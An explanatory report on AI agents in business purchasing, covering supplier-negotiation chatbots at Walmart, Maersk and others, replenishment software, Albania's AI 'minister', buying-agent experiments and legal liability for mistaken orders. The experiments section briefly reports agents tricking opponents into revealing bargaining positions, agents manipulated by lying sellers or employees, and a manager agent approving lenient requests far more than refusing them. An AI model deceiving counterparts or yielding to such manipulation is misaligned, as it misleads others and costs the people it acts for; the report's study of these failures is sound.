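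Suppose the pump factory pays a seal supplier after 30 days and would prefer 60. If the factory borrows at 6% a year, keeping the money 30 days longer is worth about 0.5% of the price (6% × 30/365). Its staff might let the chatbot accept a price rise of up to 0.4% in return for 60 days, and forbid it to agree to any payment in advance. The chatbot finds out whether this supplier cares more about price or prompt payment, but the staff have already decided what each is worth to the factory.

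In the Canadian trial, Walmart wanted discounts and more time to pay, and the chatbot could offer concessions in return, such as a notice period before Walmart ended a contract. The chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers, or about 57, against a target of 20%. The average negotiation took 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. It then expanded the programme to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and by late 2022 the chatbot was reaching deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached.

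That saving is well below the 2.8% to 6.8% gain per deal that Martin Rand, Pactum's chief executive, described to Kahn. Rand's figure measures profitability, which may include the value of concessions other than price.

Walmart later went further and let its AI negotiate replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). Revilla and Saenz call this stage fully autonomous but say such systems work "within guardrails", so it matches the "act within limits" level. Pactum describes the same arrangement in *Capture savings*, with customers setting rules and thresholds before launch and anything outside them going to a person.

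### Maersk, Vodafone and Honeywell

Maersk, the shipping group, became interested in automated negotiation because of a weakness in its online auctions. Jacob Gorm Larsen, its head of digital procurement, told Kahn that price-only auctions give a buyer little information about what suppliers want on delivery times or payment. Some suppliers may drop out even though they would have provided better service. In April 2021 Maersk was planning to test Pactum's software on purchases such as inland freight.

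Rand told FreightWaves in *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations* that Maersk's system contacts local trucking companies while a ship is still a couple of weeks from port and agrees on rates for particular routes. The truckers get guaranteed work, and Maersk avoids a scramble when the ship docks. Revilla and Saenz add that prices improved after repeated rounds with the same supplier, but that a human expert approves the final agreement.

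Maersk's venture arm helped fund Pactum in 2022, as Pulley (2022) reports in *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?*, so Maersk is also not a neutral source on the company.

The most impressive freight figures come from companies that sell the software. In *A top 5 global logistics company achieves 29% lower trucking route rates*, Pactum claims a 96% success rate in securing new routes for an unnamed customer, at rates 29% lower than existing ones. A general fall in trucking prices could explain some or all of that difference. In *Autonomous Procurement*, Atherton (2025) claims that software from Trimble, Atherton's employer, gets cheaper rates 90% of the time, but doesn't specify what the rates were cheaper than. Trimble's software follows rules, so it may be closer to robotic process automation than to an agent.

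Vodafone, the telecommunications group, launched its Autonomous Procurement Platform in July 2021, before the software was autonomous enough to justify the name. Suppliers could join only by invitation, and used the platform to answer requests for proposals, negotiate contracts and submit documents. About a year later, it had 1,000 users in 11 countries, according to *Vodafone*, a case study by Pega, the software company that helped build it.

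These numbers describe people using a platform, not decisions made by software. In January 2025, Vodafone procurement manager Richard Boyce described autonomous procurement to Procurement Magazine (2025) as a direction for the future. He expected experts to keep control of radio networks and global brand deals, with AI in a supporting role. Revilla and Saenz class Vodafone's negotiations over maintenance and operations contracts as semi-autonomous, meaning software may adjust some terms within set limits but people keep the critical decisions.

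More recently, Pactum has reported more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell, an American industrial group, and a 10% improvement in payment terms. If that means paying after 66 days instead of 60, the benefit is modest. On $1 million of yearly purchases, Honeywell would hold about $16,400 more cash, worth roughly $1,000 a year at 6% interest, or 0.1% of the spending.

| Company | What the software negotiates | Delegation level | Published scale |
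|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Terms with small suppliers; later, replenishment terms | Act within limits | 89 suppliers in the 2021 trial |
| Maersk | Trucking rates | Act after approval | None |
| Vodafone | Maintenance and operations contracts | Mostly act after approval | 1,000 platform users |
| Honeywell | Supplier terms, including payment dates | Act within limits, by Pactum's description | Over 2,500 negotiations |

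None of these accounts gives the share of orders or spending that agents handle. Vodafone issued about 800,000 purchase orders a year, according to ProcureCon Marketing's *Vodafone Is Using AI and Automation to Drive Procurement* (2020), and Pega puts its yearly spending at €25 billion. In 2021 Vodafone suggested that the platform might eventually handle sourcing from start to finish for a quarter of its spending, according to TelcoTitans' *Smart shopping*. That would be about €6 billion a year. If the platform took the smallest purchases first, and Vodafone's orders varied in size as much as the paint company's, it would handle well over half of the orders.

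PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. A manager can still approve such terms before anyone signs, so a binding contract doesn't mean the agent acted unsupervised. Maersk and Vodafone had both begun using AI negotiators by 2022, but people at both companies still made the final decisions, according to 2025 accounts. The two companies seem to have expanded their use of the agents faster than they gave them authority to decide.

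### Why small and repeated purchases come first

Pactum's 2021 prices help explain the pattern. One option was $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. With 200 deals a year at the lowest fee, each deal costs $1,200 ($600 for the negotiation and $600 for its share of the licence). If the saving is 1.5%, as at Walmart, it covers that cost within a year on contracts worth more than $80,000. If a human buyer's time costs $3,000 per negotiation, the contract has to be worth $200,000 to break even at the same saving.

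Without the chatbot, contracts between those two sizes would usually not be negotiated at all. A mediocre deal may still improve on the old terms, and if the negotiation fails, those terms stay in place. By contrast, an experienced team would otherwise negotiate a radio network contract, and a small mistake in it could cost more than the whole programme saves.

Repeat purchases involve fewer decisions, and past prices show whether an offer is reasonable. The relationship matters less when the customer never gave the supplier much attention. Kahn notes that some suppliers may resent dealing with a chatbot, though Rand said others felt better heard than before. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case from the Thunderbird business school, lists maintaining supplier relationships among the difficulties.

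This suggests a limit on how far the current approach can go. Rand told FreightWaves that the aim was to handle 80% of a company's non-strategic negotiations and leave people to focus on the most important 20% of suppliers. If those suppliers receive 80% of the company's spending, a common rule of thumb, agents would negotiate at most about a fifth of it, close to Vodafone's 25%. These targets date from 2021 and 2022 and may have risen since as models have become much better, but the reasons for caution over the largest contracts remain.

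Nomia (2025) announced in September that Vodafone had chosen its platform, which combines AI with human experts, to manage tail spend (some of Vodafone's small purchases) worldwide.

### Software that has reordered stock for decades

Long before chatbots could negotiate, companies let software decide when to buy more of something. In automatic replenishment, the software places an order when stock falls to a reorder point. A common formula is

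reorder point = d × L + z × σ × √L

where d is average weekly use, L is the delivery time in weeks, σ is the standard deviation of weekly use, and z sets how cautious the company wants to be. If the factory uses 6 seals a week with a standard deviation of 2, and delivery takes 3 weeks, then z = 1.65 gives 18 + 5.7, or about 24 seals. This leaves roughly a 5% chance of running out before a delivery arrives.

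In supplier-managed inventory, the supplier sees the customer's stock or sales figures and decides what to send, usually between an agreed minimum and maximum. In the best-known example, Procter & Gamble began managing Walmart's stock of some P&G products in the late 1980s. The customer hands the decision to a company with an interest in selling more, which may seem riskier than handing it to software.

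The scale of either practice is hard to measure. The Census Bureau's figures for electronic orders include automated purchases but do not separate them from those that people chose. Large retailers depend on automated reordering because they have so many decisions to make. A chain of 200 supermarkets that each reorder 30,000 products a week makes six million decisions, which would take more than 400 full-time employees at ten seconds each. Replenishment software therefore probably handles a far larger share of orders than AI agents do.

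People had already chosen the supplier, as with the car parts ordered by EDI. A planner can also check the formula by hand and override the order. Most errors are small and correct themselves, since the software orders less next time if too much arrives. Some customers with supplier-managed stock pay only when they use or sell the goods, so the supplier bears much of the cost of sending too much.

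The main danger is wrong data, which can ruin a business if there are thousands of errors. For example, if a clerk enters a delivery time of 30 weeks instead of 3, the reorder point for seals rises from 24 to 198. The software, which orders in batches of 40, would immediately buy 200 seals, enough for 33 weeks.

The American retailer Target came close to that when it opened stores in Canada in 2013. Joe Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* (2016), an investigation for Canadian Business, describes product records that were only about 30% accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. Warehouses overflowed while shelves stood empty. Some employees switched off automatic replenishment for certain products so that the system would not report them as out of stock. Target left Canada in 2015. Bad data was only one of its problems, but the case shows how a long-trusted method of automatic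 buying can fail in a new setting. An AI agent might notice that 30 weeks is an odd delivery time for a seal, but it would rely on the same records.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system with a human-looking avatar. Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). Taken literally, the plan applied the highest level of delegation to a whole country's public contracts.

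A decree made Rama responsible for the virtual ministry, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. A month after the announcement, Diella was still giving simple answers on the government's public services website, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Rama's office said in writing that Diella does not make administrative or legal decisions on its own, Transitions reports in *Albania's AI Turn*.

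Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, dismisses the current AI system's procurement role as political communication and expects the government to buy a different system for tenders. Changes to the procurement law in 2024 allow AI to help draft tender requests, support electronic auctions, freeze and unfreeze tenders when a bidder complains, and monitor contracts. These uses don't include awarding contracts, and freezing a tender is the closest of them to a decision.

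The timetable is also unclear. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into public procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. According to an October Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, she promised a start within the autumn. In November Rama said that the government was ready to begin building the new system, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella's planned work is mostly preparation. It would collect a bidder's records from more than 40 public registers and help write specifications and evaluate bids, while people make the decisions.

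Rama presented Diella as a remedy for corruption, but software cannot easily prevent corruption when people rig a tender before it starts. Brojka warns that a system trained on corrupt awards could keep favouring the same bidders. Prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella over allegedly rigged tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Those tenders did not include Diella's own development, and prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August 2026. By Rama's figures, the share of tenders negotiated without competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, before AI had any part in awarding them.

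Public buyers elsewhere mostly use AI to advise, prepare or check. Brojka cites a 2025 mapping by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 54% of AI uses in public procurement supported planning, 31% supported tendering and only 4% supported operations. Brazil's audit office uses a system called Alice to look for fraud, and Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI to make up for limited staff. These systems may influence who wins a contract by flagging a suspicious bid, but an official still has to act on the warning.

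### Successes without a denominator

Pactum reports more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending on its platform, but that is not the amount its agents negotiated. Companies that sell buying agents also choose which customers to write about, so a customer that gave up after a trial would be unlikely to appear in their success stories.

This selection can make an ordinary product look excellent. Suppose 20 companies try an agent that saves 1% on average, and their results vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best two results would average about 4.3%. A seller who published only those two would be reporting accurate numbers, but a new customer should still expect to save 1%.

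Product labels can also make it hard to tell how much purchasing an organization has handed to AI. PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026) covers a product whose new agents guide employees through purchase requests, assign accounting codes to order lines and match invoices. This is useful clerical work, but a customer could adopt the whole platform without letting an agent choose any suppliers.

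Some failures are also easier to see than others. Target's became public because the company closed all its Canadian stores. It is harder to notice when an agent accepts slightly worse terms than a human buyer would have obtained, and few companies run the comparison that would reveal it. Most accounts also end when the supplier agrees to the deal. If a seal supplier that cut its price by 1.5% later delivers late and halts a production line, the loss will appear in the factory's costs but probably not in the savings reported for the negotiation.

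## Experiments with agents that buy and negotiate

Researchers can test buying agents more closely than companies usually do because they can repeat the same purchase hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. Most of their results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for identifying the kinds of errors agents make than for estimating how often current agents make them.

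### Negotiating

The largest experiment is a contest that MIT's Sloan School of Management held in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agents played a buyer and a seller bargaining over a chair, a landlord and a tenant over a rental contract, and a recruiter and a candidate over a job, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. With the chair, one side's gain was the other's loss, but the other two cases had several terms, so both sides could gain by trading one term for another.

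Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, so only the instructions differed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) used a second model to score each set of instructions for warmth (being friendly and empathetic) and dominance (being assertive). Warm agents did better overall than ruthless ones, mainly because they reached more deals. The terms of those deals were somewhat worse than colder agents got, while dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. One agent told to win by ruthless tactics did poorly because its opponents kept walking away. The overall winner prepared for every negotiation by ranking its goals and deciding when it would walk away, and it reached agreement 81% of the time. Some agents also tricked opponents into revealing their bargaining positions,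 so a company should not assume that its agent will keep its highest acceptable price secret.

For a company, the errors that matter at this step are overpaying and losing a deal it needed. Which is worse depends on what happens when talks fail. Suppose a friendly agent agrees on new terms with 80% of suppliers and saves 1.5% on each deal, while a tough one agrees with 50% and saves 2.2%. If the old terms continue after a failure, the results are almost the same: the friendly agent saves 1.2% of total spending and the tough one 1.1%. If a factory needs pumps next week and has no old terms to fall back on, the tough agent is a much worse choice.

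Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Many small suppliers of a very large customer are in that position. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects, which could explain part of the difference.

An agent's underlying model may matter more than its negotiating style. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had $100 to spend and let agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving them beforehand. Anthropic ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model,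 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less on average, about 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Instructions to bargain aggressively did not significantly change what buyers paid. This is compatible with the MIT result, because the MIT agents all used one model, and a modest effect of bargaining style could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

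People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. A company whose suppliers use better agents could overpay for a long time without noticing. The 12% figure comes from used belongings, which have no list price. It is probably too high for standard industrial goods such as pumps, because a buyer could spot an excessive price by comparing rival quotes. One agent also bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A buying agent with access to accurate stock records should catch that kind of mistake.

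Neither experiment shows how well people would have done in the agents' place. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared 216 people, several advanced language models and purpose-built statistical programs in the same bargaining games. The people and the language models achieved similar total gains, although the models traded more conservatively. The statistical programs gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers. A company may therefore do better with a specialized program than with a language model or a human buyer in narrow, repeated negotiations, such as those over trucking rates.

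### Choosing between offers

Before negotiating, a buyer has to find suppliers and compare their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this step in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents acting for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 restaurants or contractors, asked the businesses' own agents about prices and services, and paid for an order.

The score treated an order that missed any of the customer's requirements as worth nothing. If a customer's items normally cost $20 in total, a correct order was worth $40 to that customer, so paying $18 to a restaurant that met every requirement gave a benefit of $22. Paying $16 to a restaurant without the parking the customer had asked for gave a loss of $16. Purchasing often works like this too, since a cheap pump with the wrong seal is useless.

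When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Showing them 100 search results instead of three cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw.

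Every model also tended to take the first offer it received. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never did. For a company, this means favoring whichever supplier answers fastest, which costs money whenever a later quote is better. A purchasing department can remove most of this bias by setting a closing date and showing the agent all the quotes together, which is how the buyer at the pump factory already works.

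Some models also paid businesses that lied about themselves. GPT-4o and two small open models did so often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every kind of deception the researchers tried. Vulnerability varied widely between models of roughly the same period, so a company would have to test the one it uses.

Putting all the offers on one page leaves another problem, which is that agents care where on the page an offer stands. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and badges, and recorded what three models bought. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of choosing product j is

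P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + ... + e^(U_8))

Here U_j is the product's attractiveness, the sum of separate effects for its position, price, rating and so on. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 and being in the second column adds 0.557. If all eight products are otherwise identical, the model is e^1.781, or 5.9, times as likely to buy the one in the second column of the top row as the one in the bottom right corner, which is 27% of purchases compared with 4.5%.

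By the same estimates, a product's attractiveness to Claude Sonnet 4 falls by 1.623 times the logarithm of its price. A seller in the top row could therefore charge e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, times as much as in the bottom row and sell equally often. The factor is 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When another AI rewrote one seller's product description, that seller's share rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, by as much as 24 percentage points.

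Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias. Telling them to put price first as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges, but some of the position effect remained. The bias also shifted from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so a company would need to repeat its tests after each update.

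The agents in these experiments had a vague task, to pick a good product for a typical person, whereas a company buying a pump would have a specification that rules out most of the alternatives. On simple instructions to stay within a budget or buy a certain brand or colour, the newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested made almost no errors. They were less reliable at spotting small savings. GPT-4o overlooked an otherwise identical product that was 1% cheaper more than a quarter of the time, and GPT-4.1 still missed slightly cheaper items about 9% of the time. Missing a 1% saving on a quarter of purchases costs only about 0.25% of the price on average, or 50 cents on a $200 order. Position bias could cost much more, but a company can check for it by showing the agent the same quotes in several random orders and seeing whether its choice changes.

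### Running a shop

Shop experiments test agents on the whole process of choosing, ordering and selling goods. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling metal cubes far below cost.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item and could compare suppliers' prices and delivery times in a web browser. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Adding a second agent as manager helped much less. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as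 it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper.

The improved shop still worked at the "act after approval" level, since Anthropic gave it no way to pay and a person checked every purchase. The check was useful because staff could still mislead the agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. A company that only compared prices would miss both kinds of error, being deceived and committing to something illegal.

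Anthropic's partner in the project, Andon Labs, has since given agents more authority. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent runs its shops and cafés, with sub-agents for procurement, logistics and customer messages, and human employees for physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where an agent called Luna controls stock, prices and dealings with suppliers. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes the stock as random, with far too many candles.

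The company's Stockholm café is a better test of purchasing, because a kitchen uses up its supplies and employees soon notice wrong orders. The agent, called Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. That headline overstates the café's success. About three weeks after opening, the café had sold just over $5,700 in goods and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

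Mona failed at the first step of a purchase, working out what the organization needs, because it did not know or did not consider what was in the kitchen. Nobody deceived it, and it may have paid a fair price for the eggs. A rule allowing one order per supplier per day would have saved most of the delivery fees but would not have prevented the egg purchase.

### What a mistake costs

Whether such errors should stop a company from delegating depends on how their cost compares with the cost of preventing them. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders a year of $200 each. If 1% are wrong and each wrong order loses half its value on average, the 100 bad orders cost $10,000 a year, or $1 per order placed, before considering who bears the loss.

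Approving every order by hand would probably cost more than the losses it prevents. If an approver needs five minutes per order and costs $40 an hour, approval costs $3.33 per order, or about $33,000 a year, and prevents losses of at most $10,000. An approver who catches 60% of the errors would prevent $6,000 of losses.

More generally, approval is worthwhile when c × e × L is greater than a. Here c is the share of errors the approver catches, e is the agent's error rate, L is the average loss from a wrong order and a is the cost of approving one order. If L is half the order's value, approval is worthwhile for orders above 2a/(c × e). The table shows this threshold for a = $3.33.

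| Agent's error rate | Approver catches every error | Approver catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6,667 | $11,111 |
| 1% | $667 | $1,111 |
| 5% | $133 | $222 |

A company with a 1% error rate should therefore let the agent place $200 orders alone and have someone approve $20,000 orders, where the expected loss is $100 per order. Even at a 5% error rate, approving $200 orders would be worthwhile only if the approver caught at least two-thirds of the mistakes. These figures also count every error against the agent, although human buyers make some of the same mistakes.

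The calculation is less reassuring if errors come in groups. A supplier that finds a way to fool an agent can use it on every order, and an update to the model can change thousands of choices overnight. A 5% chance each year of a fault that ruined half of the orders would add $25,000 to the expected annual loss (5% × 5,000 × $100), bringing the total to $35,000, slightly more than the cost of approving everything. But the company could find such a fault much more cheaply by checking a few orders at random every day. If half of the orders are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong order about 999 times in 1,000.

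### How far capability is the limit

Capability no longer seems to be the main obstacle to letting AI agents place small, repeated orders with approved suppliers. The agent only has to stay within a budget and follow a specification, which models from 2025 could already do almost without error in simple tests. If a company still has someone approve each $200 order, the more likely reasons are poor records, no rules about when an agent may act alone, or a manager who does not want to answer for the agent's mistakes.

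Capability still matters a great deal when agents choose unfamiliar suppliers or negotiate large contracts, because the other side can profit from misleading the agent and one bad award may cost more than several years of wrong $200 orders. Agents also struggle to choose what to buy when the necessary facts are not in any system, as in the café without a stove. Rules can reduce these problems, as the second phase of Anthropic's shop suggests. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

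The judgement about small orders is fairly secure because it holds even if the error rate is two or three times the assumed 1%. The judgement about suppliers and contracts is less secure because models have improved quickly since most of these experiments, and current ones may be much harder to fool. The true error rate will depend heavily on a company's own records. A company could measure it by having an agent draft every order for a month while the buyers work as usual, then examining the cases where the agent and the buyers disagree.

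## Who is liable when an agent buys wrongly

When an agent buys wrongly, the company using it usually has to pay for the mistake. Suppose the pump factory wants 1,000 bearings at €8 each, and its buying agent orders 10,000 from a regular supplier. The bill comes to €80,000 instead of €8,000. The usual check before payment will not catch the error, because the order, the receipt and the invoice all show 10,000. If the factory keeps 1,000 bearings and sells the other 9,000 for €3 each, it loses €45,000.

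Whether the factory has to absorb that loss depends on whether the order binds it, whether it can undo the mistake, and whether it can recover money from the software's maker.

### Does the order bind the factory?

An AI agent's order can almost certainly create a contract in the United States. The main US law on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers automated orders. In Massachusetts's version, published by the Massachusetts General Court as *Section 14*, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An agent and a person can also form one.

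The factory can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody there meant to buy 10,000 bearings. Under the act, the necessary intention comes from setting up the software and using it. The same reasoning applies to much older systems, such as a computer that sends a purchase order when stock falls below a set level.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 and which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), a court may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Unless the two parties have agreed on a different procedure, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected. The user need not be the operator, so the factory would probably still be responsible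 if a software company ran the agent on its own servers.

In the small Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

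The case is weak authority for business purchasing because it came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned misleading advice to a consumer rather than a mistaken order. But similar reasoning could apply if the factory's agent promised a supplier regular orders that the factory never intended to place. It could also help the factory if the supplier's chatbot wrongly said that customers may return unopened boxes.

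### Can the factory undo the mistake?

Under UETA, the answer depends partly on how 1,000 became 10,000.

| Cause of the error | Rule | When the factory can escape the order |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's agent chose the wrong quantity | The ordinary law of mistake | Mainly when the supplier caused the mistake or had reason to know of it |
| The number changed in transmission | A special rule, if both companies had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors | When the factory followed the procedure and the supplier did not, and the procedure would have caught the error |
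| A person typed an extra zero on the supplier's automated website | A special rule for people dealing with another party's software | When the site gave no chance to correct the error, and the person reports it promptly, returns the goods as instructed and has not benefited from them |

The most generous rule protects people who make mistakes while dealing with machines, but it does not cover a mistake by the factory's own agent. A company that replaces a person with an agent may therefore lose some legal protection, although the person would not have had that protection on a website with a confirmation screen.

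Under the ordinary law of mistake, the outcome depends largely on what the supplier knew. If the factory has ordered 1,000 bearings every quarter for five years and a sales clerk notices the jump to 10,000 but says nothing, the factory has a reasonable case. But if the supplier's software accepts the order automatically, no person has noticed the jump.

The best-known judgment on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices. This left too few normal orders on the exchange, so its software closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. The software bought ether for them at the best price on offer, from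 a program run by another trader, B2C2.

That price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. A B2C2 director had written it into the program as a fallback for when there were too few other orders to work from. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A majority of the judges ruled that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Both sides' trading software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the judges looked at what the programmers knew from when they wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found no such conduct. They also declined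 to consider what the traders would have agreed face to face, because the companies had chosen to trade without a right to review each contract.

The factory would probably have trouble with the same test. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly abnormal, but an order for 10,000 bearings is not, and the supplier's programmer presumably wanted the software to accept large orders. The factory's case is stronger in one respect, because its mistake was about the quantity, which is a term of the contract, while the Singapore judges found no mistake about the terms of the trades.

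The test is harder to apply to AI agents, whose output can vary and whose programmers did not write a rule for each case. *Quoine* leaves open whose knowledge counts for such agents, a problem that *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses. For instance, the supplier's agent might record that the order is ten times the usual size and accept it anyway, without any employee seeing the record. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on a user's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

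The Model Law includes an optional article on unexpected actions. It would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the factory could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it, and if the supplier knew or should have known that the factory did not expect it. The factory might not meet the first condition if the software maker had warned that the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, because the guide treats information about how a system works as possibly relevant to what its user could expect.

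Acting quickly may help the factory more than any of these arguments. If a buyer refuses goods that the seller can sell to someone else, American sales law usually limits the seller to compensation for its loss. Suppose the supplier has not yet shipped the extra 9,000 bearings and makes €1.50 profit on each. Its claim would be around €13,500 plus expenses, less than a third of what the factory would lose by accepting the bearings and reselling them.

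### Settling the question in advance

Two companies can also agree in advance who bears the cost of a faulty order. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the European Law Institute, offers clauses that companies can add to a framework agreement or an online marketplace can put in its terms. The institute had not adopted the draft as of May 2026.

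By default, each company bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. The draft gives several ways to treat an "unexpected outcome". The parties can define that term by limits in the contract, by reasonable expectation or by the settings the user chose. Suppose the factory and the supplier agree that no automated order may exceed 2,000 bearings. Under one version, an order for 10,000 does not bind the factory if it promptly tells the supplier it rejects the order, but if it waits too long, it must honour the order. Another version only lets the factory object and ask for a joint review, so the supplier can still hold the factory to the order.

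These clauses help more when an agent malfunctions than when its owner is careless. The draft also requires each company to promise that its system's settings match the contract, so if the factory forgot to enter the limit of 2,000, it would itself be in breach. The details of the contract also mattered in *Quoine*. The exchange had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the judges found that no term of its contract with B2C2 allowed this.

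### Can the factory recover from the software maker?

Software cannot own property or pay damages. Under American law, responsibility for an agent's mistake must fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or another legal person, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The Model Law covers only matters between buyer and seller. It leaves any claim against the software provider to other law, which usually means the provider's contract with its customer.

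Such contracts commonly favour the provider, which typically refuses to guarantee that the software's output is correct, makes the customer responsible for checking it, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. The provider also caps its remaining liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Providers often offer an indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders, but it usually applies to copyright or patent claims rather than bad purchases.

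A cap of this kind depends on the price of the software, not on how much the agent can spend. Suppose the software costs $50,000 a year and the agent places the 10,000 orders of $200 from the earlier example. Its ordinary errors would cost $10,000 a year, which is below the cap, though the provider may owe nothing because it never promised accurate output. A faulty update that ruined half of the orders would cost $500,000, and the cap would limit any recovery to $50,000. A large customer might negotiate a higher cap, but a medium-sized factory probably can't.

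The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. But only natural persons can claim under it, for harm such as injury or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, so a company with 9,000 surplus bearings has no claim. Separate model rules that the European Law Institute adopted in 2025 cover the supply of digital assistants as well as their use, but only for consumers.

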